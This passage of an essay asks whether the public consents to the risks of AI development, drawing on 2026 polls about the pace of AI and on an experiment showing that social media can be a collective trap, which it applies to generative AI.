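Matthew Barnett argues that people who favor fast development disagree with their critics about the risks and benefits, and would want AI even if nobody were competing with them. If he is right, the trap explains little of the gap between developers and the public. But that wouldn't by itself entitle developers to act on their own judgment. A surgeon who thinks an operation is worth a 5% risk of death still needs the patient's consent. If the patient refuses, the surgeon can argue but can't operate, even if the surgeon has the better estimate of the odds. On this view, a developer that exposes strangers to a serious risk needs their permission as well as good reason to think the risk is worth taking.

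Consent can't require everyone's agreement, because that would forbid almost everything, including driving, which endangers other people daily. Refusing to build AI also has victims if AI would have cured people who will otherwise die. In 1972, the legal scholar George Fletcher suggested that drivers have little ground for complaint against one another because they impose roughly equal risks, but that someone who imposes a much larger risk than they receive owes compensation for the harm. Frontier developers clearly impose such a risk on the public, and nobody could pay compensation after an extinction.

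Societies usually handle such cases by letting a legislature decide for everyone. This is weaker consent than a patient gives, but it has some value because voters can replace the legislators. It works less well when one country's legislature allows a risk that the whole world bears.

Using a product is weaker evidence of consent when the product is hard to avoid. In a survey of 2,055 British adults for King's College London in June 2026, 70% thought it would be difficult or impossible to avoid AI even if they wanted to. People who never use a chatbot also face the same risk of extinction from AI as people who use one all day.

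### What people tell pollsters

If consent depends on what people want, surveys are relevant evidence. American polls in 2026 found similar views on the pace of AI. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports the AP-NORC figures.

| Poll | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, February | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% |
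| AP-NORC, published in October | 64% | 27% | 8% | Not given |

Small changes in a question can move these numbers. YouGov (2026) found in early May that 71% of Americans thought AI was moving too fast. When it asked a similar question about three weeks later, 71% of Democrats, 66% of Republicans and 59% of independents gave that answer, which means the overall figure must have been lower. Still, no reasonable rewording would turn a majority of over 60% into support for going faster.

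The bigger limitation is that these questions don't mention any trade-offs. People who say AI is moving too fast might change their minds if slowing down meant waiting two more years for a cancer drug. Or they might want an even slower pace if pollsters gave them a developer's own estimate of the risk. So we can't tell from the answers whether a delay of 60 to 90 days would satisfy anyone.

About eight in ten Americans told AP-NORC that it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and nearly as many wanted it to protect workers. About half gave the same importance to promoting innovation, and slightly fewer to competing with China. Ortutay and Sanders mention that President Trump opposes a slowdown because of China, so the public ranks the main public argument for racing below control and jobs. Still, nearly half the country considers competing with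 China highly important, and some of those people would presumably accept more risk to stay ahead.

Americans have grown more wary of AI, especially the young. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* reports that 52% of adults were more concerned than excited about AI in June 2026, up from 37% in 2021. Among those under 30, the share rose from 31% to 55%. But opinion has also moved the other way at times. Gallup reports that attitudes improved for two years before cooling in 2026.

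Many people may hold these opinions weakly. In June 2026, ONS, the British statistics office, found that people most often named the cost of living (88%), the National Health Service (78%) and the economy (70%) as important issues facing the country. Someone can think AI is moving too fast and still vote entirely on the price of food. A politician can ignore that person's view of AI without losing their vote, which helps explain how a large majority can want something for years without getting it. AI could quickly become a more important issue to the public if many people lost their jobs to it. 71% of Americans already expect it to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years.

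Public opinion on AI also varies between countries. *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026) reports that half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in 2025, and that concern was lower in many of the 24 other countries Pew surveyed, including South Korea, at 16%. South Korea is rich, whereas Jones' model might lead us to expect more enthusiasm in poorer countries, which have more to gain from growth. South Koreans may trust their government more, or they may think of AI as a national industry rather than something foreign companies do to them. Whatever the reason, Americans can't speak for the world, and a treaty that matched their opinion could impose a delay on people elsewhere who don't want it.

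### Products that people wish did not exist

Defenders of the industry can point out that people who complain about AI keep using it. Quinnipiac University (2026) found that 51% of Americans had used AI to research a topic, up from 37% a year earlier. In the Pew survey, 30% of adults said chatbots made them more productive, and only 5% said the opposite. Economists normally infer that people who choose a product are better off with it.

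That inference can fail if the product makes life worse for people who don't use it. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2024) tested this with American college students who used TikTok or Instagram. The researchers asked each student how much money they would want to deactivate their account for four weeks. To encourage honest answers, they told students that the choices could be carried out.

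They then described a larger study that would go ahead if two thirds of the students at a university signed up. First they asked how much they would have to pay a student to leave if the other participants were also being paid to leave. Then they asked whether the student would rather have everyone stay or everyone leave, and how much money it would take to change that choice.

| What happens for four weeks | Average for TikTok users | Average for Instagram users |
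|---|---|---|
| The student leaves alone | Wants $55 | Wants $47 |
| The student leaves after the others have left | Wants $39 | Wants $37 |
| Everyone leaves together | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

The average TikTok user would want $55 to quit TikTok alone but would pay $24 to have everyone quit. The $79 difference measures how much worse it is to be the one student without TikTok than to live where nobody has it. Judging by these valuations, 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users would be better off if the platform didn't exist. The most common reason users gave for staying was fear of missing out. Including students who did not use TikTok raised the average amount people would pay to get rid of it from $24 to $43.

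Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap and compare it to a prisoner's dilemma. They also ran the experiment with map apps, which students wanted to keep even if everyone else lost theirs, so the students probably didn't just dislike technology companies or get excited by the idea of a mass exit.

The dollar figures are less reliable than the pattern. Only 57% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users were willing to take part, and those who refused probably valued the platforms more. But 39% of the Instagram users who refused still said they would prefer a world without Instagram. The students put the chance that the large Instagram study would happen at only about 45%, so some may have answered the last question carelessly. Those who thought it more likely were more eager to get rid of the platform, which suggests that the doubt did not create the result.

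Generative AI could be a similar trap. A student who writes essays without help may get lower marks than classmates who use a chatbot, and so might use one too while wishing that nobody did. TechRadar's *It's not just you* reports a YouGov poll in which 42% of British adults, and 55% of those aged 18 to 24, would get rid of generative AI entirely if they could. Pew found that most Americans under 30 use chatbots. If most young Britons do too, some of them must be using a product they would get rid of.

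This is weaker evidence than the social media experiment, because respondents give up nothing by telling a survey they would abolish AI. Those young people may also want AI gone because they fear for their jobs or dislike fake videos. In that case they would be objecting to harm from other people's use of AI, as with pollution, rather than feeling trapped into using it themselves. Economists have asked people how much they would need to be paid to give up generative AI for a month, but that amount, like the $55 figure, is for quitting while everyone else keeps using it. A proper test would offer a whole class the chance to give up chatbots together.

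Work on such traps in AI is still mostly theoretical. *Braess's paradox of generative AI* (2025) models people choosing between asking a chatbot and asking an online forum. Each person who switches to the chatbot makes the forum less useful for those who stay. If the chatbot's owner trains it to maximize revenue, users can end up worse off than if they had only the forum. The original Braess's paradox is that opening a new road can make everyone's journey slower.

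*Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse* (2026) describes a commons problem in which using AI for a task saves a person effort, but the output enters the data that future models learn from and makes those models worse. It concludes that individually sensible use "will assuredly and profoundly reduce collective welfare" unless someone intervenes, which is much too confident. Models have kept improving while the internet has filled with their output, so developers seem able to filter their data or find other ways to train.

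If people are in a trap of this kind, it is a coordination failure among the public, and an agreement among developers would not end it. Even if the developers merged, the new company would still profit from customers who buy its product because everyone else has it, and it might make the trap worse. Bursztyn and colleagues note that companies gain by making life unpleasant for non-users, citing the green bubbles that mark messages from people without an iPhone. Customers would need a rule that covers all of them. For instance, a school that bans chatbots from coursework frees all its students at once, which no student could do by quitting alone.
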